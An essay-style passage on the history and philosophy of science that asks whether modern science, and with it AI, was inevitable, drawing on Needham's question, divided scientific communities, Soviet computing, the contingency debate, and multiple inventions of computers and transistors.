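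The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives more weight to politics. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that Europe was divided into many states but had a single market for ideas. No ruler could suppress a theory everywhere, because its author could move, as Descartes did when he settled in the Netherlands. Scholars across the continent wrote to each other in Latin and competed for reputation among the same peers. An emperor of a united China, by contrast, could end a line of inquiry throughout the country. The medieval Islamic world is a possible counterexample to this theory, because it was also divided among rival courts, and its scholars moved between them and shared a language.

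The Dutch historian H. Floris Cohen gives chance a larger role. In *How Modern Science Came into the World* (2010), he argues that a body of knowledge is most likely to change when people carry it into a new culture. Greek science had this opportunity in Baghdad, medieval Europe and Renaissance Europe, but Chinese science never did, so in his account it had fewer chances of a breakthrough. Cohen thinks invasions cut short the best period of Islamic science, and that a breakthrough was possible in several places but certain in none.

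In *The Invention of Science* (2015), David Wootton emphasizes Columbus's voyage, which showed Europeans that there were large things the ancients had not known. They began to think of knowledge as something to discover rather than recover from old books, and printing let them challenge each other's claims in public. China had printed books for centuries before Europe did, so printing can't have been enough to produce modern science.

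Jack Goldstone's account is the least favourable to inevitability. He argues that Asia's leading economies were roughly level with Europe's until about 1800, and that Britain pulled ahead because it combined experimental science with engineering. In a 2006 essay, he imagined that William of Orange's invasion of England in 1688 had failed. He suggests that Newton's science would have had much less support under a Catholic king allied to France, and that the steam age might not have followed. It is hard to believe that so much depended on one landing, but Goldstone does name a specific event that could have gone differently.

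Each of these explanations fits Europe, since each author chose it for that reason. But Europe around 1600 had corporations, rival states, Greek books, printing and news of America all at once, and there is no second scientific revolution to show which of them were necessary.

### What one occurrence can show

Barnett and colleagues compare technologies with eyes. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina, because such an eye is a good way to see. Farming likewise arose separately in different societies. Modern science, as far as anyone knows, arose only once, which makes it more like human language, which only one living species has.

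Some historians think Needham's question has no answer. Sivin holds that historical research cannot explain why something did not happen, and he compared the question to asking why a person's name is missing from page three of the day's newspaper. He also thinks that China did have a scientific revolution by the criteria historians use, but without the social consequences they expect. *Wang Hsi-Shan*, an encyclopedia entry on a seventeenth-century astronomer, credits him and two contemporaries with this revolution because they changed how Chinese scholars practiced astronomy. But they were responding to European methods that Jesuit missionaries had brought to China.

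That contact ended China's separate attempt before anyone could see where it would lead. Elman (2007), in *China and the World History of Science*, rejects the idea that Chinese scholars lacked curiosity. They took up Euclid's geometry, spherical trigonometry and logarithms, but other European science reached them late or not at all. The Jesuits taught Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the earth, while keeping works by Copernicus, Galileo and Kepler in Peking for their own use. When the Jesuits' schools in Europe closed in the eighteenth century, news of the latest science stopped arriving, and Chinese scholars learned what calculus could do for engineers almost a century late. In 1793 a British embassy to the emperor carried an air pump and models of Watt's steam engine but never presented them. Others in Britain had already rejected showing machinery, fearing that the Chinese would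 copy it.

A single success is therefore weak evidence of how likely success was. Suppose that four civilizations each had a thousand years in which modern science could have begun, and that it began once. The expected number of beginnings in such a period could then be anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6, the usual 95% range for a single event in a Poisson model. The average wait for modern science would be between 180 and 40,000 years. Even the single success is weaker evidence than it looks, because Needham could have asked his question only in a world where modern science had begun.

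The claim that modern science made AI inevitable starts from the scientific revolution, so it could be true even if that revolution was not inevitable. Saying that AI was inevitable from the invention of farming, or from the control of fire, requires assuming that modern science was bound to begin, and the evidence for that is poor.

### Scientists divided by war

Science divided more than once after it was established. In 1914 the First World War split scientists between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effects. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500. Scientists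 held 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

In papers from 160 leading journals, the share of citations going to the other camp's recent research fell by about 85% relative to the share going to home research. Citations to the other camp's prewar research did not fall in this way. Scientists apparently cited less of the enemy's new work because they had not seen it, not because they were snubbing the enemy.

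Iaria and colleagues then checked whether the two camps kept studying the same topics. They compared the titles of papers using a method that treats words such as "manifold" and "topology" as related because they tend to appear in the same titles. After 1914, titles became 0.47 standard deviations less similar to those from the other camp, relative to titles from home, and the similarity didn't return to its prewar level until 1930. There was no such change in neutral countries. Leaving out chemistry, the science most involved in making weapons, barely changed the results.

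If each field had only one obvious next step, the two camps should have kept to much the same topics. Instead, their topics began to diverge almost immediately, though only moderately. Titles show what people were studying, not what they found. Two groups can also study the same things in a different order, and a few years is too short to distinguish this from a lasting difference.

The division also slowed research. American biochemists had relied heavily on German work, while American biologists had relied mostly on American work. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. More generally, scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research produced fewer results worthy of a Nobel nomination. Each half of a divided scientific community therefore advances more slowly than the whole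 would, and any discovery that needs work from both halves will come later.

### Two kinds of mathematics

The Soviet Union cut its mathematicians off for much longer. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* attacked Nikolai Luzin, a leading mathematician, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. His colleagues soon published almost entirely in Russian. Officials opened letters to and from other countries. In the late 1940s the security police investigated the control theorist Yakov Tsypkin because an American reader had written to him about a paper.

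*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) shows how different Soviet and American mathematics had become by the 1980s. The Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but the Soviets published 40% more than the Americans on integral equations and only 6% as many on statistics.

Borjas and Doran attribute this mainly to where influential mathematicians happened to build up particular fields. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school of probability theory from the 1930s and attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who as a young man solved one of the famous problems David Hilbert had set in 1900. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds, the study of curved spaces of any dimension. Neither country produced as much in the other's speciality as its size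 would suggest. Politics also played some part. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who knew some of his Soviet counterparts, thought they avoided statistics because handling the state's figures was dangerous.

When the barriers fell around 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers from before 1990 received about 40% more attention than expected from the earlier trend. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. He then asked a Soviet visitor and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

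This is good evidence that a large, well-funded community can leave whole areas thinly explored for decades. It is weaker evidence that the Americans had missed those results altogether, since a mathematician may cite a Soviet paper because its proof is neater.

### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens when a field loses one important person. It identifies 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, matches the small fields they had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived, and compares the number of papers in both groups before and after the death.

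The dead scientists' collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more, enough to make up for the fall within five years. The increase was largest, at about 38%, among papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. The dead scientists had seldom controlled grants or journals (only three had recently sat on a funding panel), so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them.

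The newcomers worked on the field's central problems, but they drew on different and more recent research and rarely cited the field's own earlier papers. The leader's death changed how the field approached these problems but didn't stop the work, as Merton would have expected. This evidence is limited, however. These scientists died at about sixty on average, after making most of their discoveries, so it doesn't show what their fields would have been like if they had never lived. They also worked in crowded areas of modern biology, where replacements are easy to find.

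### Whether the important results were duplicated

A defender of inevitability can accept that divided communities choose different topics but argue that both still reach the results that matter. This fits the evidence that important problems attract more people and have higher rediscovery rates. Clancy proposes testing this by taking the hundred most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that never left the country and counting how many had a Western equivalent.

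Without such a count, we have only examples, several of which support the reply. Leonid Kantorovich worked out linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it independently in the United States in 1947. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow each discovered that a fast method for solving any one of a large family of hard computing problems would yield a fast method for all of them. Borjas and Doran mention a radiation belt around the earth that NASA announced as a discovery in January 1962. Soviet rockets had detected it in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports were already in print.

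Other examples go against it. In the 1950s Soviet physicists began to build tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that use magnets to hold the hot fuel for nuclear fusion. Western laboratories wanted fusion just as much but were working on other designs, and they switched to tokamaks only after hearing the Soviet results in 1968. In Moscow in 1962, Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how radar waves scatter from edges. The US Air Force later translated it, and it helped American engineers design stealth aircraft. In both cases the two sides had the same goal, but one learned an important way of reaching it from the other.

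The 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1992 were highly productive, but American mathematicians with similar interests published less after they arrived, and Borjas and Doran found no sign that total output grew much. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may have already reached the United States or had American counterparts. But universities had a fixed number of posts and journals a fixed number of pages, so total output might not have grown even if the ideas were new.

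The reply is probably right about many results that both sides could see were important, allowing for delays of a few years. It is much less certain for the methods and specialities that lead to them.

### Soviet computers and learning machines

Soviet computer scientists also did work that overlaps with the early history of AI. In Kyiv, Sergei Lebedev's team built a computer called MESM, which ran its first programs around 1950. The team knew that the Americans had electronic computers, but it had little access to the designs. At Moscow State University, Nikolai Brusentsov completed a computer called Setun in 1958. Unlike nearly every other computer, it worked in base three, with the digits −1, 0 and 1. It was reliable and cheap, but the authorities ended production after about fifty machines.

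Soviet researchers also made original contributions to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by fitting itself to data. In the late 1960s Alexey Ivakhnenko, also in Kyiv, developed what he called the group method of data handling. He knew of the perceptron, an American learning machine of the 1950s, but trained his networks in a new way. Each unit takes two inputs, *u* and *v*, and computes

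y = a + bu + cv + duv + eu² + fv²

For each unit, the program chooses the six coefficients that best fit one part of the data. It then tests the units on another part, discards the poor ones and uses the outputs of the rest as inputs to a new layer. It keeps adding layers until the predictions stop improving. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers, decades before deep networks became popular in the West. He published the work in an American engineering journal, so Western researchers could have built on it, but few did.

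In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when a program that does well on its training examples can be expected to do well on new ones. An English version of their paper appeared in 1971, but most Western computer scientists didn't notice it until the 1980s. Around 1990 Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in New Jersey, which had better computers and plenty of data. There he and his colleagues turned some of his Soviet work into the support-vector machine, which became one of the most widely used methods of machine learning. The theory became influential only after this move, though it had been available for twenty years.

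Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv where Ivakhnenko worked, proposed a national computer network in 1962 to manage the Soviet economy. It would have had a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. The Politburo rejected the full plan in 1970, a year after the first link of the American network that grew into the internet. Soviet engineers had the idea early enough, but no organization had both the power and the wish to build the network. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry between ministries, each of which wanted to control its own information.

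By then the government had decided to copy American computers. In the late 1960s, against Lebedev's advice, it based its main line of machines on IBM's System/360 so that they could run the many programs already written for it. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet factories later copied American minicomputers and microprocessors too. Each copy saved years of design work, but engineers could begin only after the original was on sale, so the country stayed behind.

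Historians give several other reasons for the lag. Factories met their targets by producing a set number of machines, whether or not customers could use them. Secrecy kept military advances out of civilian industry, and Western governments restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. Borjas and Doran add that the Soviet state spent relatively little on fields that needed equipment. As late as the 1980s, computer science was among the five most popular fields for American mathematicians but not for Soviet ones.

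The Soviet record is therefore stronger evidence that the theory of machine learning was inevitable than that the machines were. Even Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first world computer chess championship in 1974, ran on a British computer. But we can't tell from this record what Soviet engineers would have built without IBM, because copying its machines took money and people away from their own designs. Lebedev's successors might eventually have caught up or fallen further behind.

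## Whether a different science could have succeeded without AI

Soviet and American scientists worked apart for decades, but they had started from the same physics and mathematics. Philosophers have asked whether scientists could develop quite different theories and do just as well with them. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking named the two sides of this debate in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). Inevitabilists think any equally successful inquiry into the same questions would reach equivalent results, while contingentists think it might not. If the contingentists are right, there could have been a science as good as ours that never led to AI.

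### Hacking's conditions

A year later, Hacking (2000) defined inevitability precisely in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* Correct results are inevitable in his sense if any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would "at least implicitly contain or imply the same results". Results can be inevitable even if people might have failed at physics or never taken it up. A different successful investigation also need not state a result explicitly, as long as the result follows from what it does state.

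This is too weak to show that AI was inevitable. Kinzel's survey of the debate, *State of the field*, notes that Hacking's "results" include theories and experimental facts but not technology. People could therefore know everything that AI depends on and never build it. The word "implicitly" weakens the claim further, because a science can imply results that nobody has worked out, as the axioms of arithmetic imply countless unproved theorems, and engineers can't use a result they don't know. The debate still matters because AI could hardly have been inevitable if the science behind it was not, unless some other science would have served equally well.

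Much depends on what "successful" means. Hacking takes an example from immunology. In 1998 researchers reported why a mother's immune system doesn't reject a fetus, although half of its genes are foreign to her. The placenta makes an enzyme called IDO, which destroys an amino acid that the mother's immune cells need for an attack. Hacking can imagine an immunology as good as ours in which nobody ever studied IDO. But if doctors learned to prevent some miscarriages by injecting IDO, and "as successful" meant preventing those miscarriages, any equally successful immunology would have to include IDO, and its discovery would be inevitable by definition. He therefore asks only for comparable successes, so the other immunologists might be unable to prevent those miscarriages but able to treat Down's syndrome in the womb.

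The same difficulty arises with AI. If a science must produce intelligent machines to count as successful as ours, then AI was inevitable, but only because of how we defined success. By the looser standard, a science with no AI and much better medicine might qualify. The science of 1930 had relativity, quantum mechanics and vitamins without electronic computers. Comparable successes after that are harder to imagine without them. John Kendrew's team in Cambridge needed a computer to work out the first three-dimensional structure of a protein in the late 1950s. Scientists elsewhere with similar ambitions would have had good reason to mechanize arithmetic, though a machine that does arithmetic is a long way from AI.

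Adding conditions can also make an inevitability claim trivial. In the 1670s the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer, a superb observer, timed the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons, and his work implied that light travels at about 140,000 miles a second, well below the modern figure of about 186,000. Someone who thinks any careful measurement would give the modern figure can reply that Rømer lacked modern instruments. But the claim is then only that people who use our methods and make no mistakes will get our answers, which Hacking calls close to "an empty platitude".

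Hacking's own position is a compromise. He thinks that history determines which questions make sense to scientists, which he calls "live" questions, but that once scientists have a way of investigating a question, the answer depends on nature. A different science might have had different live questions, and so have reached results that differ from ours without contradicting them.

People asked early on whether a machine could think. In 1637 René Descartes argued that no machine could use words well enough to answer whatever anyone said to it, and a century later the French doctor Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued that people are machines themselves. But neither could test the idea, so it wasn't live in Hacking's sense until people had machines to try it on.

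### Weinberg's aliens and Bohm's particles

Philosophers cite the physicist Steven Weinberg more than any other inevitabilist. He believed that physicists feel the "pull of reality" and that, wherever they start, they will in time reach the same final theory. He thought rival theories could appear along the way, but further research would eliminate them or merge them into a common framework. He expected that if we ever met intelligent aliens and translated their scientific works, we would find that they had discovered the same fundamental laws. His prediction was conditional on research continuing, since he knew that governments could stop paying for particle physics.

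Hacking doubts that translation is a fair test. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, he points out that we could interpret the aliens' language only by assuming that they share many of our beliefs. We might then reject any translation in which their physics looked unlike ours. This objection seems too strong, because we could also compare predictions. Hydrogen glows red at a wavelength of 656 nanometres on any planet, and if the aliens' theory gave the same figure, the agreement wouldn't come from our translation.

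Two theories can make the same predictions and still describe different worlds. In the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Niels Bohr and others developed in the 1920s, a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, and physicists can calculate only probabilities. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory with the same predictions in which every particle always has a definite position and moves according to exact laws. Its drawback is that a particle's motion can depend instantly on other particles far away, though the Copenhagen interpretation has a similar problem.

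The physicist and philosopher James Cushing argued in 1994 that Bohm's theory could have come first. Trizio explains in *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* that Cushing thought physicists of the 1920s already had the theoretical tools for it and lacked only a few results. One was a proof that the theory's instant connections can't carry signals faster than light, which would conflict with relativity. With those results, physicists might well have preferred Bohm's fairly familiar picture of the world to the very strange one they adopted. Louis de Broglie presented a similar theory in 1927, but he gave it up after other physicists criticized it.

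This is a strong case for contingency, because it relies on a real theory and a small change in the order of events. But that change would have made little difference to AI. Bohm's theory uses the same equations for its predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so engineers who believed it could have designed the same transistors. The change might have affected what physicists studied next. John Bell was thinking about Bohm's work when he proved his theorem of 1964, which later became important in quantum cryptography.

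In *Constructing Quarks* (1984), the sociologist Andrew Pickering argued that particle physicists in the 1970s could have kept their older theories and instruments and built an equally successful physics without quarks. In his view, scientists adjust theories, equipment and data until they fit together, and more than one good fit is possible. Even if he is right, his example doesn't threaten the inevitability of AI, because chip designers need to know how electrons move through silicon but not what protons are made of. A stronger challenge would need an equally successful science that had neither electronics nor any substitute for it.

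### The demand for an alternative

Inevitabilists often challenge contingentists to produce a successful alternative science or, in Hacking's phrase, to "put up or shut up". *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* (Aylward, 2019) sets out the French philosopher Léna Soler's reconstruction of the argument. According to this argument, contingentism is plausible only if there is an existing alternative that is a genuine science, addresses similar questions and has equal value. Since nobody has produced one, the argument goes, contingentism is not yet plausible.

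Soler replies that scientists rarely keep two rival theories going for long. Once they choose one, they stop developing the other, so historians looking for alternatives find only unfinished ones. And if a contingentist did produce a good rival, an inevitabilist could always say it would turn out worse in the end. Kidd (2015) adds in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility* that no critic could build a science to win an argument, because doing so takes a great deal of money, a long time and a whole community of researchers.

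These replies explain why we would see no alternative science even if one had been possible, so its absence is weak evidence for inevitability. But they are not evidence that one was possible.

Aylward objects to the demand itself, because it treats inevitability as the normal view and puts the whole burden of proof on the other side. One could just as well ask inevitabilists for a single result that could not have been otherwise. Inevitability may also no longer be the normal view among philosophers. *Science as It Could Have Been* (Soler, Trizio and Pickering 2015) collects fifteen contributions on the subject, and none of them defends strong inevitabilism, according to *Review of Science as It Could Have Been*.

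Aylward's better point is that the sciences are too varied for a single verdict on whether their results were inevitable. If we showed that physicists could have done without quarks, we still wouldn't know whether they could have done without the laws of heat. Philosophers should therefore consider one result at a time, and Aylward suggests looking for researchers who reached it by independent routes, or trying to do without it and seeing how far one gets. This approach suits AI well because AI depends on a limited number of results, some of which may have been much harder to miss than others.

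Soler doubts that even a perfect experiment would end the argument. She imagines two groups of physicists who study the same things in isolation for a long time and then compare their theories. If the theories disagree, inevitabilists can say that more research will reconcile them. If the physicists do reconcile them, contingentists can say that doing so changed both theories. This is less of a problem for machines, because if two isolated groups each built one that could do most intellectual work, we could test both machines without first deciding whether the groups had the same theory.

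### Contingent on what

Hacking once asked readers to rate themselves from 1 (strong inevitabilist) to 5 (strong contingentist), and gave himself a 2. In *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, Martin (2013) argues that such a scale is a mistake because there are different kinds of contingency. Scientists might have led different lives, worked in different institutions, used different methods, interpreted their data differently or accepted different theories. Geneticists, for example, might have experimented on an animal other than the fruit fly and still have arrived at the same theory of heredity. Bohm's theory is an example of a different interpretation. Someone who thinks that AI's methods were contingent and its mathematics inevitable is no more or less of a contingentist than someone who thinks the reverse.

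Martin also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Beatty. An outcome may be contingent because the process is unpredictable, so the same starting point could lead to different results, as when rolling a die. Or it may be contingent *upon* something, meaning that a different starting point would have led to a different result. Most claims that science is contingent are of the second sort, and they are incomplete until someone says what the outcome depended on.

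Kinzel observes that this brings the two sides closer. Inevitabilists nearly always attach conditions to their claims, and contingentists usually name causes. "AI was inevitable once there were cheap chips" and "AI was contingent upon cheap chips" can both be true of the same history. The two sides disagree about which conditions mattered and how easily they could have failed.

Kidd concludes that inevitability with conditions attached is just a form of contingency. He thinks humility requires us to be contingentists, because no one could show that all the conditions were inevitable too. This goes too far. As with the choice of a starting date, conditions make the claim trivial only if they assume nearly everything, and the condition that research continues doesn't. Humility is also a reason for caution on both sides, since failing to prove that AI was inevitable doesn't make it likely that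 people could have missed it.

The philosopher Ronald Giere has suggested that a result can become inevitable once no plausible event could prevent it. Kidd mentions a colleague's example from the Second World War, in which the Allies' victory was not inevitable in early 1939 but was by late 1944. AI may likewise have been contingent in 1900 but inevitable decades before anyone built it.

### Popper's argument

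Karl Popper had a more general objection to claims about where history is going. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws that scientists can discover and use to foresee the future. His main argument is short:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods.

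The second step is the important one. Anyone predicting a discovery in full would have to describe it, and would then already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to explain the rim, the spokes and the hub, and so invents it.

The argument is good, but it is about what people can predict, while the inevitability claim is about what would have happened. An outcome can be settled even if no one can know it in advance, just as the millionth decimal digit of pi was the same before anyone calculated it.

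People can also expect to reach a goal without knowing how. A burglar who tries a new combination every five seconds on a lock with 10,000 combinations will open it within fourteen hours. The burglar doesn't know which combination will work, but knows that one of them does and that the list is finite. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold with furnaces and acids, and no number of attempts would have been enough. A forecast that general-purpose machine intelligence would arrive therefore needed evidence that it was possible and some reason to think the search would not take forever.

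Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, and ruled out only those that depend on new knowledge. AI did depend on new knowledge, so he would probably have rejected forecasts of it. His reasoning justifies rejecting forecasts of how AI would work, and is a good reason to distrust precise dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They were nowhere near it by 1985, but sixty years after his prediction they could do a good deal of it, using methods quite unlike the ones he had been working on. He was largely right about the direction of progress, and the inevitability claim doesn't depend on the date.

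### What brains prove

Everyone who has tried to build an intelligent machine has known that the human brain already does intellectual work, whereas the alchemists had never seen a furnace turn lead into gold. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, less than most light bulbs used to need. Evolution produced it without foresight. Unless thinking requires something beyond physics, as Descartes believed, no law of nature forbids a physical object from doing it. In the terms of Bostrom's conjecture, this made general intelligence look like a possible technology long before any machine had it.

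Brains are also hard to overlook. A science could do without quarks or IDO, but it is difficult to imagine a successful biology in which nobody wondered what the brain does. This makes it more likely that a different science would eventually have reached the question of machine intelligence.

But the existence of a thing in nature doesn't mean that people can make it, or make it soon. Birds showed for thousands of years that something heavier than air could fly, and when people built aeroplanes, the wings didn't flap. Stars run on nuclear fusion, but physicists didn't get more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered to the fuel capsule until 2022. The brain is therefore good evidence that artificial intelligence is possible, but poor evidence about when people would build it or what it would look like.

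### What the universal machine adds

In 1936, mathematicians gave three different definitions of computation. Alan Turing's was based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a table of rules. Depending on its table, a machine might add numbers or sort them. Turing then showed how to write the table for a universal machine, which reads a coded description of any other machine from its tape and does whatever that machine would do.

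One device can therefore do the work of all the others, given the right program and enough time and tape. This meant that nobody had to design special hardware for AI. A computer that a company bought to work out its payroll could in principle run any AI program, however slowly, if it had enough memory.

Together, the brain and the universal machine suggest a stronger argument:

1. Brains do intellectual work by physical processes.
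2. A computer can simulate those processes as accurately as necessary.
3. Therefore some program would make a universal machine do the same work.

The second step is a claim about physics that Turing did not prove. The mathematician Roger Penrose rejected it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), arguing that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. The AI systems of 2026 make this dispute less important, because they do much of the same work as a human brain without simulating one.

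Even if all three steps are right, they don't provide a way to find the program. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs just 100 bits long, which is far too short for an AI model, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Turing's proof also doesn't establish how fast a program will run. The proof would still hold if the program took a thousand years to answer a question, but such a program would be useless.

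### Doing without the theory

A science without Turing's theory could probably still have produced computers. Konrad Zuse, who finished a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently hadn't read Turing's paper. As with the steam engine, people could have built the machine first and worked out the theory afterwards. Engineers who used one computer for many jobs would soon have noticed how general it was, even if they couldn't have proved it.

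It is harder to say what would have happened in a science that never took up digital machines. Its engineers might have used analogue ones, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. An analogue machine can learn from examples without running a program in Turing's sense. In one version of the perceptron, built around 1960, electric motors turned dials to strengthen or weaken the connections between its parts.

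But analogue machines are hard to copy. No two sets of components are exactly alike, so the settings that work in one machine may fail in another, and engineers might have to train each machine separately. A digital model is a list of numbers that anyone can copy without error. With only analogue machines, engineers might have built systems that recognized speech or steered aircraft, but they would have found it very difficult to train one large model and run it for a billion people.

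## Which steps towards AI were made more than once

Engineers adopted digital machines, and today's AI depends on those machines and about a dozen other steps. Most of these steps were made more than once, though not always independently, and some came much longer after they had become possible than others. Estimates of these delays are rough because deciding what counts as a prerequisite involves hindsight.

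### Babbage's engine and the century after it

The adding machine seems to have been invented twice independently. Wilhelm Schickard designed one in Tübingen in 1623, and Pascal apparently knew nothing of it when he made his own nineteen years later. Gottfried Leibniz, by contrast, was carrying on other people's work. He built a calculating machine that could multiply, to improve on Pascal's, which was made for adding and subtracting. He had also read Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reasoning is a kind of "reckoning", in which people add and subtract ideas as they would numbers, and he planned a language so exact that two people who disagreed could calculate who was right.

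In 1834 the English mathematician Charles Babbage began to design the Analytical Engine, a machine of gears that would take its instructions from punched cards. The design included a "store" for numbers and a "mill" to work on them, and the machine could choose its next step based on an earlier result, so it was in effect a general-purpose computer. Babbage took the cards from the Jacquard loom, which had used them to weave patterns since 1804. He built only small parts of the engine. The British government had already spent about £17,000 on a simpler machine of his without getting a finished one, and in 1878, seven years after he died, a committee of scientists declined to recommend building the Analytical Engine.

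Two people later designed machines of the same kind as Babbage's. Percy Ludgate, working in Dublin, published his design in 1909 and had apparently begun it before he heard of Babbage. His machine multiplied using a table of index numbers, while Babbage's used repeated addition. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo knew Babbage's work, and explained in 1914 how to build such a machine with electromagnets. Neither built a full machine. One independent redesign in 75 years suggests a rediscovery rate of a little over 1% a year, though an estimate based on a single event is unreliable.

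Babbage failed because he lacked money and customers, since clerks who did arithmetic by hand were cheap. He had the knowledge he needed. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished the calculating part of another of his designs, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could make, and it worked. But even a finished engine wouldn't have led quickly to AI. Babbage expected a long multiplication to take a few minutes. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, does about 175 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces, which would take about a million years at three minutes each.

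### Computability and the first computers

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement in logic is valid. To prove that none could, someone had to define a mechanical procedure. Alonzo Church in Princeton and Turing in Cambridge did so separately in 1936, and Turing added an appendix to show that their definitions agreed. Emil Post in New York described an imaginary worker who marks boxes according to a list of instructions, a design very close to Turing's machine. Post knew of Church's work but not of Turing's.

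All three had learned from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to turn statements about mathematics into statements about numbers. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, calls such an advance an "unlocking idea". One of his examples is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 paper, which set out a plan that two mathematicians separately completed in 1896. Such duplicates are good evidence that the last step was easy to reach, but if Gödel had published his work twenty years later, Church and Turing might have been later too.

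The theory of switching circuits has a stronger claim to independent discovery. Between about 1935 and 1941, Claude Shannon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Akira Nakashima in Japan and Viktor Shestakov in Moscow each worked out that George Boole's algebra of logic describes circuits made of relays, which are electrically operated switches. Boole had published his algebra in 1847 and relays were older still, so the step had been possible for more than eighty years. By the 1930s, telephone exchanges had become so complicated that engineers needed a way to design their circuits.

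The same relays went into some of the first computers:

- Zuse built his Berlin computer of 1941 from relays, after starting on an earlier machine in the mid-1930s.
- George Stibitz of Bell Labs made a small relay adder at his kitchen table in 1937, and had a full calculator working by 1940.
- John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry, at Iowa State College, built an electronic machine by 1942 that solved systems of equations and did nothing else.
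- Howard Aiken of Harvard proposed a programmable calculator in 1937, and IBM finished it in 1944.
- Tommy Flowers, a British telephone engineer, built the electronic Colossus, which codebreakers began using in early 1944.
- John Mauchly and Presper Eckert completed ENIAC, a much more general electronic machine, in Philadelphia in 1945.

These six inventions were not all independent. Mauchly attended a demonstration of Stibitz's calculator in 1940 and spent several days with Atanasoff in 1941. In 1973 an American judge ruled that ENIAC's inventors had derived the electronic computer from Atanasoff. Aiken knew of Babbage's work. But Zuse was cut off from the Americans, and Flowers worked in secret. Even on a strict count, at least four people started independently within a few years of each other.

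A century after Babbage, several computers appeared in quick succession. Relays had existed for about a hundred years and suitable electronic circuits for about twenty. The main change was that aircraft designers, physicists, artillery officers and codebreakers now wanted far more arithmetic than clerks could do. Once demand was that strong, it seems very likely that someone would build a computer, but it could easily have happened decades earlier or later.

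### The transistor and the integrated circuit

ENIAC used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, which were hot, bulky and apt to burn out. The transistor does the same job of switching and amplifying current in a small piece of solid material. When Bell Labs went to patent its version in 1948, it found that Lilienfeld had applied to patent another in 1926. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* judges that the materials he needed to build a working device almost certainly didn't exist at the time.

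By the late 1940s the materials were good enough to make a transistor. On 23 December 1947, according to the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?*, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain showed Bell Labs officials a slab of very pure germanium with two gold contacts pressed against it. Early in 1948, before Bell Labs announced its device in June, two German physicists, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, made an amplifier from germanium and two contacts at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed The Transistor*, calls the resemblance between the two devices "uncanny".

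IEEE Spectrum's *Brothers of Invention* states that the two Germans, Mataré and Welker, had essentially the same device before Bell's announcement. Mataré had been studying how two contacts on a crystal affect each other. This supports their independence, which some might doubt because they applied for patents after hearing of the announcement. Newswise's *How Europe Missed the Transistor* dates the device to May 1949, but that seems to be when the French authorities showed it to the press.

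The two teams still had a common background in wartime radar. Radar receivers needed semiconductors, and both the American and the German radar programmes had paid for research on them. The world would probably have had a transistor within months even without Bell Labs, but both teams would probably have been later without the radar research. The second invention did not lead to a second industry. The French government lost interest, Mataré and Welker went home to Germany, and American companies developed the transistor.

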